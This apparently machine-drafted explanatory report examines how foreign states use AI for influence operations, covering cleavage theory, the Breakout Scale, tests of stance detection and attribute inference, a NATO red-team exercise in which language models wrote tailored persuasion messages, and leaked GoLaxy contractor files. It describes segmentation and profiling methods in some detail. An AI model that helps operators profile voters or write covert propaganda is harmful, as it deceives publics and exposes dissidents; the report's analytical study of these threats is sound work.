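# How Foreign States Use AI to Find and Exploit Social Divisions

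## What it means for a foreign state to find and widen a social division

A foreign state that exploits a social division tries to weaken a rival by aggravating quarrels among the rival's people, usually while hiding its part in them. The quarrel may be about race, religion, region, class or party. Governments did this long before computers. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) reports that networks with links to Russia and China have also used artificial intelligence to do this since at least 2022.

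Most of the tools are forms of machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some of it sorts texts or people into categories. Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can also write text. It is easy to show that operators (the people who run these campaigns) use such software, but much harder to tell whether it makes them better at finding and widening divisions.

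### Cleavages and dislike

Political scientists call such a lasting division a social cleavage. It is a line, such as class, religion, ethnicity, region or party, along which people take opposing political sides. The classic account, *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (Lipset and Rokkan, 1967), traces the parties of Western Europe to four such lines. These divided the central state from ethnic, linguistic and religious minorities in the provinces, the state from the church, landowners from industrialists, and workers from employers. The paper's clearest case is the Netherlands, where for close to a century Catholics, orthodox Protestants and secular liberals lived in three separate subcultures, held apart by their own networks of associations.

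*Lipset and Rokkan meet data* (Emanuele and Marino, 2025) points out that Lipset and Rokkan never properly defined "cleavage". Later scholars settled on a three-part definition: people differ in some social characteristic, they see themselves as a group because of it, and an organisation such as a party or a union speaks for them. A short-lived dispute usually does not meet all three conditions, so software that identifies what a country is arguing about this week has not necessarily found a cleavage. Lipset and Rokkan also held that only a few of a society's many conflicts ever polarize its politics.

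Lipset and Rokkan thought a regional cleavage was more likely where the region had strong ties to a foreign centre of culture or trade. Emanuele and Marino give the example of German speakers in South Tyrol after 1918, who probably felt closer to Vienna than to Rome.

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. That gap can grow to 75 without any change in the person's opinions on tax or immigration. Lipset and Rokkan described an extreme version, the "friend-foe" opposition, in which people stop fighting over particular gains and losses and reject the other camp wholesale. They thought that the more citizens a country has in such oppositions,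 the greater the danger that its politics will break down altogether. A hostile government therefore has reason to care about dislike as well as opinion.

### Influence operations and their audiences

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St. Petersburg that ran fake American accounts, secretly organised two rallies in Houston on the same day, one against an Islamic centre and one in its defence. Nimmo (2020) uses the case in *The Breakout Scale* to show how hard such efforts are to judge.

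The definitions of influence operations have concealment in common. Nimmo's requires at least some covert activity, and the one in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) requires operators to hide their identity or intentions. Neither requires false content. Hanhijärvi uses a narrower concept, information manipulation, which requires a coordinated campaign, false or knowingly distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. A fake American persona that posts a link to an accurate news story is part of an influence operation but arguably falls outside Hanhijärvi's definition. This difference matters particularly for divisive campaigns, which often exploit real grievances.

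Audience segmentation means sorting a population into groups that are expected to respond to different messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that a technology company in Istanbul sold for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Its builders used Claude to profile voters in each of the country's 222 constituencies from census and electoral data, paying attention to disputes over race, religion and royalty. Anthropic traced the platform to a company, not a foreign government, so it illustrates the technique but is little evidence of what states do.

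### Five steps

The work of widening a division breaks down into five steps. A small campaign in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) ran through most of them. ("PRC" is the People's Republic of China.)

1. Find a division. The operators, who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, picked up an existing American argument over whether data centres push up electricity bills. Some of their material came from a regional newspaper.
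2. Choose the people to reach. They addressed ordinary American households, and OpenAI reports no finer sorting than that.
3. Make the messages. They had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips.
4. Distribute them. Accounts that were probably fake posted the results on X, next to links to genuine news stories.
5. Change attitudes or behaviour. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts, and no sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion.

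Evidence for one step of an operation is not evidence for the next. A test of how accurately software sorts voters is evidence about choosing whom to target, but it doesn't establish whether any operator acts on the results. A contractor's sales document, of which the best-known example comes from the Chinese firm GoLaxy, shows what the seller wanted a customer to believe it could do. AI developers can see operators planning and writing, but Anthropic says its view ends once an operation goes live. Social media platforms such as Facebook, X and TikTok usually see only what happens after that, and neither they nor the developers can directly observe what the audience thinks.

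The last and widest gap is between seeing a message and acting on it. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026), in *Maps Without Destinations*, observe that a person may see a message without taking it in, take it in without believing it, and believe it without doing anything. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments on American election campaigning, whose best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was close to zero. Those campaigns had real staff and could work openly. The comparison is imperfect, since making people dislike their neighbours might be easier than changing their vote, but it is a good reason not to assume that a large number of posts had an effect.

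A campaign's failure to spread also doesn't show that its targeting was poor. The Malaysian platform had elaborate targeting, but Anthropic found no evidence that its material had spread into genuine communities. The targeting may have been poor, or it may have been excellent but undermined by a thousand unconvincing fake accounts.

### Persuading, dividing and watching

Division sets groups against each other, whereas persuasion moves people towards a view, so a campaign to divide a country can succeed without moving the country as a whole in any direction. Suppose two groups of equal size stand at +2 and −2 on a policy scale. A campaign that persuades everyone by one point moves them to +3 and −1, which raises the national average from 0 to 1 but leaves the distance between the groups at 4. A campaign that drives them apart to +3 and −3 leaves the average at 0 but increases the distance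 to 6. A poll that reported only the average would not detect the second campaign's effect, and a poll about policy would not detect a rise in mutual dislike alone.

States seem to differ in whether they mainly want to widen divisions or win support for their own interests. *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025) describes one foreign operation for each US state and the District of Columbia. In the 26 Russian cases, by far the most common aim was to polarize Americans. In the 14 Chinese cases, the most common aim was to win support for Chinese interests. Sikora and Schafer chose the cases partly for variety and warn that the exercise was not rigorous, so the counts only illustrate the difference. Hanhijärvi draws a similar contrast, but adds that Chinese networks also amplify polarization and that their methods have moved closer to Russia's since 2019.

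Intent is hard to infer from messages alone. Anthropic found a French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites that rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic judged that the agency served whichever clients were paying, and found no government directing the work, even though the rewriting looks like a textbook attempt to divide people.

Surveillance of dissidents is a separate aim from finding or widening a social division, though it uses much the same software. That software includes sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative in tone, and stance detection, which judges whether it is for or against a named person, policy or group. Influence operators use these tools to find groups and tailor messages to them, while security services use them to identify individuals. One Iranian unit had Claude analyse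 hundreds of thousands of social media posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Such a list is very useful for intimidating the public but not for persuading it.

Surveillance and efforts to exploit social divisions can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic also banned an account, apparently linked to a commercial intelligence vendor, that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf into urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural groups. This looks like audience segmentation, but Anthropic classed it as surveillance because the system also mapped where users were and marked diaspora users as supporters or opponents of the government. The same account was also building up a stock of fake profiles, and its briefings recommended counternarratives. In OpenAI's China cases, one cluster of users made cartoons about tariffs, insulted Chinese dissidents and asked for a design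 for a system to monitor "key persons" online. If a government has a tool for sorting people by their politics, that shows an interest in its critics, but it takes further evidence to show that the government means to widen a division abroad.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators mostly grade influence operations with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020. He reasoned that nobody can measure a change in public sentiment while an operation is running. Sentiment analysis of replies covers only the people who replied, and outsiders seldom know what the operators wanted to achieve. But a message has to reach a community before it can influence anyone there, and investigators can track its spread. Investigators using the scale therefore trace content from its "insertion point", where the operator plants it, through each "breakout", where other people carry it to a new audience.

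| Category | How far the content has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no uptake beyond the starting point | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
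| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories, before the press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians who repeat the message | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
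| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 theft and leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior party officials resigned |

A rating describes one moment, and an operation can move up the scale and back down. Hostile coverage counts as spread, since a newspaper that mocks a fake account still introduces it to readers. A call for violence is enough to reach Category Six, even if nobody responds. The Houston rallies qualify because the invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, about 60 people opposed them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo doubts that the operation achieved much, and he presents the scale as a guide to potential impact.

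The scale measures spread, not attitude change, and even its ratings of spread can mislead. Anthropic gave Category Four to a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic whose material aired daily on a local radio station. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded that station. Some local news outlets also carried the content, but broadcasting on one's own station is not the same kind of breakout as fooling Reuters. The scale can also underrate quiet operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that seek virality but fits badly where operators build relationships with a few people at a time, which chatbots make easier.

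Frameworks for assessing these operations use different terms. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a research group that compared several frameworks, lists the Breakout Scale among those for "impact", while others use "effect" or "effectiveness" instead. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin use "influence" only for a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened anyway. By that definition, an operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale may have had no influence.

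### What the software added

The same comparison with what would have happened anyway applies to AI tools. Uplift is what operators can do with an AI tool beyond what they could do without it. In a Kenyan campaign that Anthropic shut down, the operator chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 posts that sounded as if ordinary citizens had written them. The uplift was in volume and natural tone, though a copywriter could have written the same posts more slowly.

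People use the term "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings, including any gain in human performance, help for malicious users in particular, and the improvement of one model version over another. Anthropic considers speed, scale and depth, and asks how much more harm an actor caused with AI than it would have caused without it. Investigators have to estimate the difference because they can't observe what would have happened without AI. The 2026 paper also warns that AI use and better results can occur together without one causing the other. For example, an operator who adopts AI may also have a bigger budget and a more motivated boss. Random assignment would separate these effects, but researchers can't give Claude to a random half of the world's propaganda offices and withhold it from the rest.

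The test for each piece of evidence is therefore what machine learning added to what a human analyst, a poll or an advertising tool already provided. Operators can often do more without machine learning than it seems. A regional newspaper was enough to alert the Chinese operators to the row over electricity. The data behind the Malaysian platform came from a census and an electoral roll. The Houston organisers found two hostile groups and got some of each into the street years before ChatGPT existed. Crediting any one tool is also hard, because operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and accounts and may use different models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes.

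Using AI can even hurt an operation more than it helps. In OpenAI's August 2026 case, a few promotional posts that Russian operators had written with ChatGPT led the company's investigators to a fake think tank, its website of copied articles and a group of Telegram channels. The operators had built most of these without OpenAI's models.

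## How well software can find political divisions and sort people by them

The Chinese operators who joined the American argument over electricity bills took some of their material from a newspaper. An operator who can't read the local press, or who wants to know which side each of a million accounts is on, might use software instead. Such software relies mainly on four techniques.

| Technique | Input | Output | Typical error |
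|---|---|---|---|
| Topic modelling | A large collection of posts | Groups of posts about similar subjects | A busy news story looks like a division |
| Sentiment analysis | One text | Positive, negative or neutral, often as a score | Angry supporters count as opponents |
| Stance detection | One text and a named target | For, against or neutral | Neutral texts come out as partisan, and accuracy drops on new subjects and languages |
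| Community detection | A list of which accounts follow, repost or reply to which | Groups of accounts that link mostly to each other | The groups are arbitrary, or have nothing to do with politics |

### Subject and tone

Topic modelling software turns each post into a long list of numbers, so that posts about similar things get similar numbers, and then looks for large groups of posts with similar numbers. Nobody has to name the subjects in advance, which is useful to someone who doesn't know the country.

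*AI in Precision Persuasion* (Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts, 2024), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, used software to group posts from 1,674 accounts, mostly in German and Russian. The software produced 90 clusters on Facebook, 115 on X and 163 on the Russian network VKontakte, which the researchers merged by hand into broader topics. The largest on Facebook and X included the war in Ukraine, Gaza and the German Green Party. Most Germans could have named these topics without the software. The topics also don't show who is on which side, because a cluster about the Greens contains both their voters and their opponents. The clusters may also be partly artificial, since the researchers noted that many posts are scattered noise and doubted whether clear clusters exist in such data at all.

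Sentiment analysis also measures a text's tone. One widely used tool, VADER, relies on a dictionary of over 7,500 words, slang terms and emojis. Ten people rated each entry from −4 to +4. The tool adjusts for negation, capital letters and exclamation marks. This approach works well on film reviews, whose purpose is to judge one thing.

Political texts are harder to classify because their tone can differ from the position they take. *Stance Detection* (2023), a practical guide for political scientists, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but hostile to Trump. In *Sentiment is Not Stance*, Bestvater and Monroe measured how often tone and position differ. They hand-labelled both in a random sample of tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration.

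| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of the march | 13,242 | 3,723 |
| Opposes the march | 494 | 2,153 |

Anyone who read positive tone as approval of the march and negative tone as opposition would classify 78% of these tweets correctly. Guessing "approves" every time would do better, at 87%. Better sentiment software wouldn't fix this, because the tone labels already came from people. An operator looking for the march's opponents among the angry tweets would mostly find its supporters, who wrote 63% of those tweets and were angry at the government.

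Tone can also depend on a group's situation. Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, compared eight pro-Israel channels with eight pro-Palestine ones. Both sides used the same vocabulary of death and victims, but the pro-Israel channels mostly used it in a neutral, report-like style, while the pro-Palestine channels were much more negative. The researchers attributed the difference to the pro-Israel channels writing as the acting party and the pro-Palestine channels as the affected party. A sentiment score would therefore make the pro-Palestine channels look much more partisan, even though the researchers chose all sixteen channels for taking a side.

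### Stance detection

Stance detection is the task of determining a text's position on a given target, which the text may not mention. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016), which set out an early version of the task, includes a tweet that expresses an opinion about Jeb Bush but must be classified by its author's stance on Donald Trump. Doing that takes some knowledge of American politics.

Targeted sentiment analysis, which scores the tone towards a named target, is closer to measuring stance but still different. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) gives the example of a tweet that is clearly negative about Hillary Clinton but clearly supports her.

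Accuracy depends heavily on the material. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues tested three methods on 736 Telegram messages they had labelled by hand. A model they trained on examples from the same channels got 72.1% right, while keyword matching and a general-purpose model without that training both scored in the low to mid 60s. Larger language models may need less preparation. *Ideological Stance Detection in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a comparison on Reddit posts about the same conflict as the Telegram messages, in which carefully instructed language models beat the older methods.

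The choice of test affects measured accuracy as much as the choice of software. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used one model, Meta's Llama 3.3, to label posts as left or right. The model was 98% accurate on a set of matched left-wing and right-wing statements, but 84.5% accurate on statements derived from a Pew Research Center survey of Harris and Trump supporters. Its error rate was nearly eight times as high on the second set. Real posts are usually messier than the statements in either set.

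Most of this research covers English and a few other well-documented languages. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) tested 28 language models on 200 political news articles in Bangla, the language of Bangladesh. Most of the models were good at spotting criticism of the government, but they struggled with neutral articles and tended to read ambiguous ones as pro-government. A map of opinion based on their results would make the Bangladeshi press look more divided than it is, because some articles in the middle would be counted as pro-government.

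### Who talks to whom

Community detection ignores what people write. It starts from a network, in which each account is a point and each follow, repost or reply is a link, and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The usual measure of a proposed grouping is its modularity, Q:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside the group, and d is the group's total degree, which is the sum of its members' link counts. L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The other term is the share that would fall there by chance. Each link has two ends, so the group holds d of the network's 2m ends. If the ends were paired at random, the chance that both ends of a link landed in the group would be about (d/2m)².

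Suppose six people form two triangles. Ann, Bob and Cat all talk to each other, as do Dan, Eve and Fay, and the only other link is between Cat and Dan. There are seven links, so m = 7. Each triangle has three links inside it, so L = 3, and its members have two, two and three links, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Putting all six people in one group gives Q = 0, and moving Cat into Dan's group gives about 0.12. The software compares many possible groupings and keeps the highest-scoring one it finds, which here is the two triangles.

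A high score doesn't prove that there are real groups. If nine people form a circle and each talks only to their two neighbours, nobody belongs to a group, and everyone's position is the same. But wherever the circle is cut into three arcs of three people, each arc has L = 2 and d = 6 in a network with m = 9, so Q is 0.33, almost as high as for the triangles.

Even a real split in who talks to whom may have nothing to do with politics, since people also cluster by language, city, profession and favourite football team. The split also depends on the platform and on which links the researcher counts. In *Political Polarization on Twitter*, Conover and colleagues (2011) studied American political tweets from the weeks before the 2010 midterm elections. The network of retweets split into a left-wing half and a right-wing half. The network of mentions, where users named or replied to one another,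 was mostly one mixed cluster because opponents were arguing. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues cite research that found like-minded clusters dominant on Facebook and Twitter but largely absent on Reddit and Gab.

Community detection also cannot determine whether a group meets the three conditions for a social cleavage, such as having an organisation that speaks for it. It can still help an operator by showing which accounts connect groups, and so where a post might spread from one to another. But somebody has to read what the members write to learn what the groups are.

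### Inferring personal details from posts

Operators who want to address a group also need to know who belongs to it. In *Beyond Memorization*, an early study of this ability in language models, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. Small clues could be enough. In one example, a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, revealed that the writer was there. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), for which there were only 40 cases.

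The researchers labelled the Reddit users by reading their comments and inferring what they could, without asking the users themselves. They scored the models only on labels about which they had been at least "quite certain". The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, and it leaves out users who gave nothing away. The comments also came from 381 forums that the researchers chose as likely to reveal personal details.

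The model's clear advantage was speed. The human labelling took about 112 hours, almost three weeks of full-time work. Staab and colleagues estimate that a model needs 240 times less time, or about half an hour, and costs 100 times less. Politics wasn't among the eight attributes studied.

Staab and colleagues kept their dataset private to protect the users, which left later researchers short of material, as *SPARC* (2026) notes. Many now test on SynthPAI, a set of comments that language models wrote in the voices of invented people. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare three methods, all running on GPT-4o. Staab and colleagues' simple method, which gives the model everything at once, scored 88.7%. An agent that works in several steps scored 88.3%, and the paper's own system, which first builds a chart of facts about each user, scored 86.7%.

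They then tested the methods on 208 real Reddit users, for whom they could check only age and sex. The multi-step agent failed on 64 of them, mostly people with very long histories. Among the 143 users all three methods could handle, the simple method from 2023 was again the most accurate, at 94.8%, against 85.3% and 82.2% for the other two. The researchers' own system typically based a prediction on about 3% of a user's posts. That suggests these guesses depend on a few revealing remarks, which people who post little may never make.

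Software can infer people's traits without a language model. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) found that much smaller models could often beat a naive guess at a Reddit user's gender, country of origin or personality type, though results varied widely between forums.

### Inferring politics

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o could identify which party people favoured. One sample was 3,511 Debate.org users who described themselves as Republicans or Democrats. The other was about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in either r/Conservative or r/democrats. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing between two groups of equal size scores about 0.5.

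| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| A single text | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A user's texts on subjects other than politics | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A user's texts on politics | 0.75 | 0.83 |

For the two lower rows, the researchers kept only the texts with the highest confidence ratings from the model. Results on single texts were weak, and older software trained on labelled examples did nearly as well, scoring up to 0.61 on Debate.org and 0.58 on Reddit. The gain came from combining many texts per person and from not needing labelled examples.

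How well people's writing on Debate.org predicted their party depended heavily on the subject. Writing about religion predicted it almost as reliably (0.74) as writing about politics, and writing about sport, music and fashion predicted it less well. The result for religion fits a country where religion and party overlap, and it may not hold where they don't.

Lee and colleagues tested only committed partisans of two parties in one country. They did not test people in the middle, who are harder to classify and are often the ones a campaign wants to move. In the Reddit test, the researchers could label users by their popularity in r/Conservative or r/democrats. An operator who wants to find American conservatives can also do so without a model, by opening r/Conservative. The model is more useful for people who never post anywhere political.

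Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, had better evidence of who people were because they used 1,384 X accounts whose owners had described themselves in a 2018 survey. They gave GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, only each account's name, and the models looked up the rest online. Of the four attributes the models tried to infer, gender was the easiest and political orientation the hardest. GPT-4o did significantly worse on conservatives than on liberals and moderates.

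GPT-4o scored above 50% at sorting people into three political categories, and o3 did not. Alizadeh and colleagues note that random guessing would get only a third right. But they had merged "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative" into the middle category. If it held more than half of the people, which seems likely, calling everybody a moderate would also have scored above 50%.

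The same researchers created 48 fake accounts as a controlled test, and X suspended 21 of them. The models still guessed the politics and gender of the suspended accounts, which showed only a name and picture, about as accurately as they did for the accounts whose posts they could read. An operator who received these answers could not tell which ones were based on evidence.

All of these results except o3's come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models would probably score higher, particularly on long histories, but they can't infer someone's politics from posts that contain no trace of them.

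### Simulated survey respondents

A language model can also stand in for people whom nobody has observed. The user describes a person, such as a 60-year-old Baptist woman in rural Georgia, and asks the model to answer a survey as she would. If this worked reliably, a foreign government could poll another country without contacting anyone there.

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave early evidence that software might be able to sort people by their politics. They described real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, to OpenAI's GPT-3 and had it predict their presidential votes. The predictions closely matched the real votes in 2012, 2016 and 2020, but were much less accurate for people who leaned towards neither party.

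In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) used the same survey for a question much closer to affective polarization. They had ChatGPT play respondents and rate political and social groups on the scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated respondents varied too little, and the relationships between their traits and their ratings were often wrong. The answers also changed with small differences in wording and when the researchers repeated the exercise a few months later. These are serious weaknesses for finding divisions, which requires measuring how far people differ.

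Language models reproduce the opinions of minority groups less accurately. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. The models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65 and the widowed, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group didn't remove the mismatch. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) found that models playing a member of a group often sounded more like an outsider's idea of the group than like its members. They also made the members too similar. An operator who based messages on such answers would be relying on a stereotype of the group.

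Models are also less reliable when used across countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) found that models' average political position also shifts with the language of the question, from −2.5 in Portuguese to +1.4 in Thai on the researchers' scale, although in many languages the position was too uncertain to distinguish from neutral. A simulated Brazilian and a simulated Thai might therefore disagree partly because the model's own position differs between Portuguese and Thai.

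### NATO's simulated campaign

Haiduchyk and colleagues combined several of these techniques in a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the adversary to learn what an adversary could do. Their topic clusters were one stage of the exercise, which was set during the wave of farmers' protests in Europe. The imaginary goal was to win over people who disapproved of the protests.

The exercise automated most of the steps from finding people to writing to them. The researchers collected posts about the protests by keyword and removed accounts that looked coordinated. A language model then classified each post's attitude to the protests. The researchers called this targeted sentiment analysis, but it was close to stance detection because their instructions counted support as positive. These steps left 1,674 accounts with about 679,000 posts. Other software grouped the posts by topic, and GPT-4o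 sorted the users into segments, suggested what might change their minds and scored how agreeable they were.

The segments differed by platform. On Facebook, opponents of the protests cared about the environment and thought that right-wing extremists had hijacked the movement. Those on X complained about disruption and lenient politicians, and those on VKontakte stressed law and order. All three groups got the same agreeableness score, −0.5, so that measure could not be used to tell them apart.

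The last stage tested five language models' writing by giving each a description of one audience and asking for either a reasonable or a confrontational message. Four wrote usable text, and the fifth, Claude, declined. Some of the messages suited their audience well, such as one for the Facebook group that praised the readers' commitment to sustainability and then argued that extremists were a small part of the protests. No one had given the model any information on how many extremists there were.

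The researchers posted nothing, so no real audience saw the messages, and they report no check of whether GPT-4o had put the right people in the right segments. They judged the messages by reading them and concluded that limited data is enough to produce "powerful messages", but the exercise could show only that the messages were fluent and on topic. Testing whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive would require experiments on real readers.

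The researchers chose the protests as their subject and the protests' opponents as their target before the analysis began, so the software did not discover the division when it found a segment of opponents. The reasonable messages were meant to bring the two sides closer together. Only the confrontational ones, which aimed to stir up anger at the government, resembled a campaign to divide.

### From labelled data to a working operation

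An accuracy score describes how software performed on the people in a test. Researchers often build tests with groups of equal size, as Lee and colleagues did, but groups in real populations are rarely equal. Consider software that correctly identifies 80% of a religious minority's members and 80% of everyone else. If it were run on 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them belonging to the minority, it would flag 4,000 members and 19,000 non-members, so about five in six flagged accounts would belong to people outside the minority. Using only the most confident guesses would reduce these errors but miss more of the minority.

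How much these errors matter depends on the operation. Someone who posts free comments in public can tolerate many wasted messages. The same error rate would be much more serious for someone who uses a fake persona to befriend people one at a time, or for a security service that draws up a list of dissidents.

Knowing a person's group also doesn't show what will influence them. In an earlier report from the same NATO centre, *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues (2024) warn that demographic categories predict behaviour poorly and that profiling by personality tends to ignore people's circumstances. They add that a segment is only useful if the campaign can reach it. They also note that critics of military campaigns that failed through crude targeting had objected to relying too much on dashboards and statistics at the expense of human contact.

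Academics ran most of these studies on public data, usually in English and with time to check their work. None of the studies covered a government using software this way. The Chinese contractor GoLaxy claimed to filter social media accounts by their owners' politics, but good results in these studies don't show that its system worked.

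## Leaked documents from Chinese and Russian contractors

GoLaxy is a data company in Beijing whose internal documents leaked in 2025. The Social Design Agency is a public relations firm in Moscow, best known for Doppelganger, a campaign of fake news websites. Files from both firms show what contractors offer to governments that want to influence foreign publics. They include sales pitches, plans and records of finished work, which are not equally reliable.

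### How the GoLaxy files surfaced

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist now at Vanderbilt University, received a link from a trusted colleague to 399 pages in Mandarin, which he doesn't read. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he thought they were spam until he noticed technical diagrams and photographs of prominent Americans. He translated parts of the text with a language model, then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin.

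In *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a podcast discussion of the leak, Benson said he at first suspected a scam and later found it hard to tell whether GoLaxy was overstating its ties to the government. Some of the leaked pages were presentations for potential clients, and others were strategy papers.

The first news report, The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), attributed the leak to an employee who was apparently unhappy about pay and working conditions. Most of the pages are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so much of the material may be older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Vanderbilt has since put the pages online as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

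Outsiders couldn't check the files at first, as Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* noted. Several things now suggest that they are genuine and came from GoLaxy, though not that its products worked. When the Times asked GoLaxy for comment, the company began deleting references to its government work from its website. Former US officials told the paper that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, also found social media accounts that it linked to GoLaxy engineers named in the files.

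### The company, its clients and its denial

GoLaxy grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. Defense One (2025) dates the company to 2010, but Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, found that it was advertising a system for monitoring public opinion in 2009. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) traced its owners through corporate records. Its largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker, and the institute holds 20%. Government entities own almost a third of the company, including indirect holdings.

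One page of the leaked files lists clients. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan*, which reports Doublethink Lab's analysis, names four: China's internet regulator, a science commission of the Central Military Commission, the government's Taiwan Affairs Office, and Unit 61716, a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. The Times adds the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. The Wire China also lists Communist Party internet committees in Tibet and Qinghai, and a buyer identified only as "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence agencies often use in procurement records.

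GoLaxy told the Times that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no government affiliation, that it had built no "bot network or psychological profiling tour", and that it had done no work related to Hong Kong or other elections. The ownership records contradict the first claim. The other two are harder to test because the evidence against them comes mostly from the leaked files.

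### The four functions of GoPro

The product at the centre of the files is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. According to The Online Citizen, GoLaxy apparently prepared its pitch for senior leaders of the Academy of Sciences. The pitch divided the system into four functions:

1. **Watching politics.** Software collects each day's political events, tracks which stories are spreading, and judges the stance and sentiment of major media and social media accounts.
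2. **Finding targets.** Software picks the most important accounts out of a large population.
3. **Writing content.** AI tools draft text, rewrite it in several styles and adapt it to particular audiences.
4. **Distributing it.** Hundreds of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms publish, comment and repost under the control of one dashboard.

Researchers have tested the kinds of software used for the first two functions and found mixed accuracy. Neither the Times nor The Online Citizen reports an error rate for GoLaxy's versions. GoLaxy claimed to take in about four million posts a day from X but only 10,000 from Facebook, so its picture of Facebook users would have been much less complete.

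GoLaxy described creating many convincing fake accounts without the platforms noticing as a bottleneck in the fourth function. Ohlberg found that the company had particular trouble on Facebook and complained of limited funding. Admissions of weakness are usually more believable than boasts, though a company that wants more money has a reason to mention obstacles.

The third function has changed most since the leaked pages were written. GoLaxy's website later advertised the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model whose open weights let contractors run it on their own machines without the developer's supervision, as Chinese police also do. Goldstein said on the podcast that the older files describe conventional neural networks, and that he and Benson extrapolated the move to generative AI partly from GoLaxy's partnerships. The files therefore do not show that GoLaxy already runs an army of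 AI personas, and the Times could not establish from them whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically.

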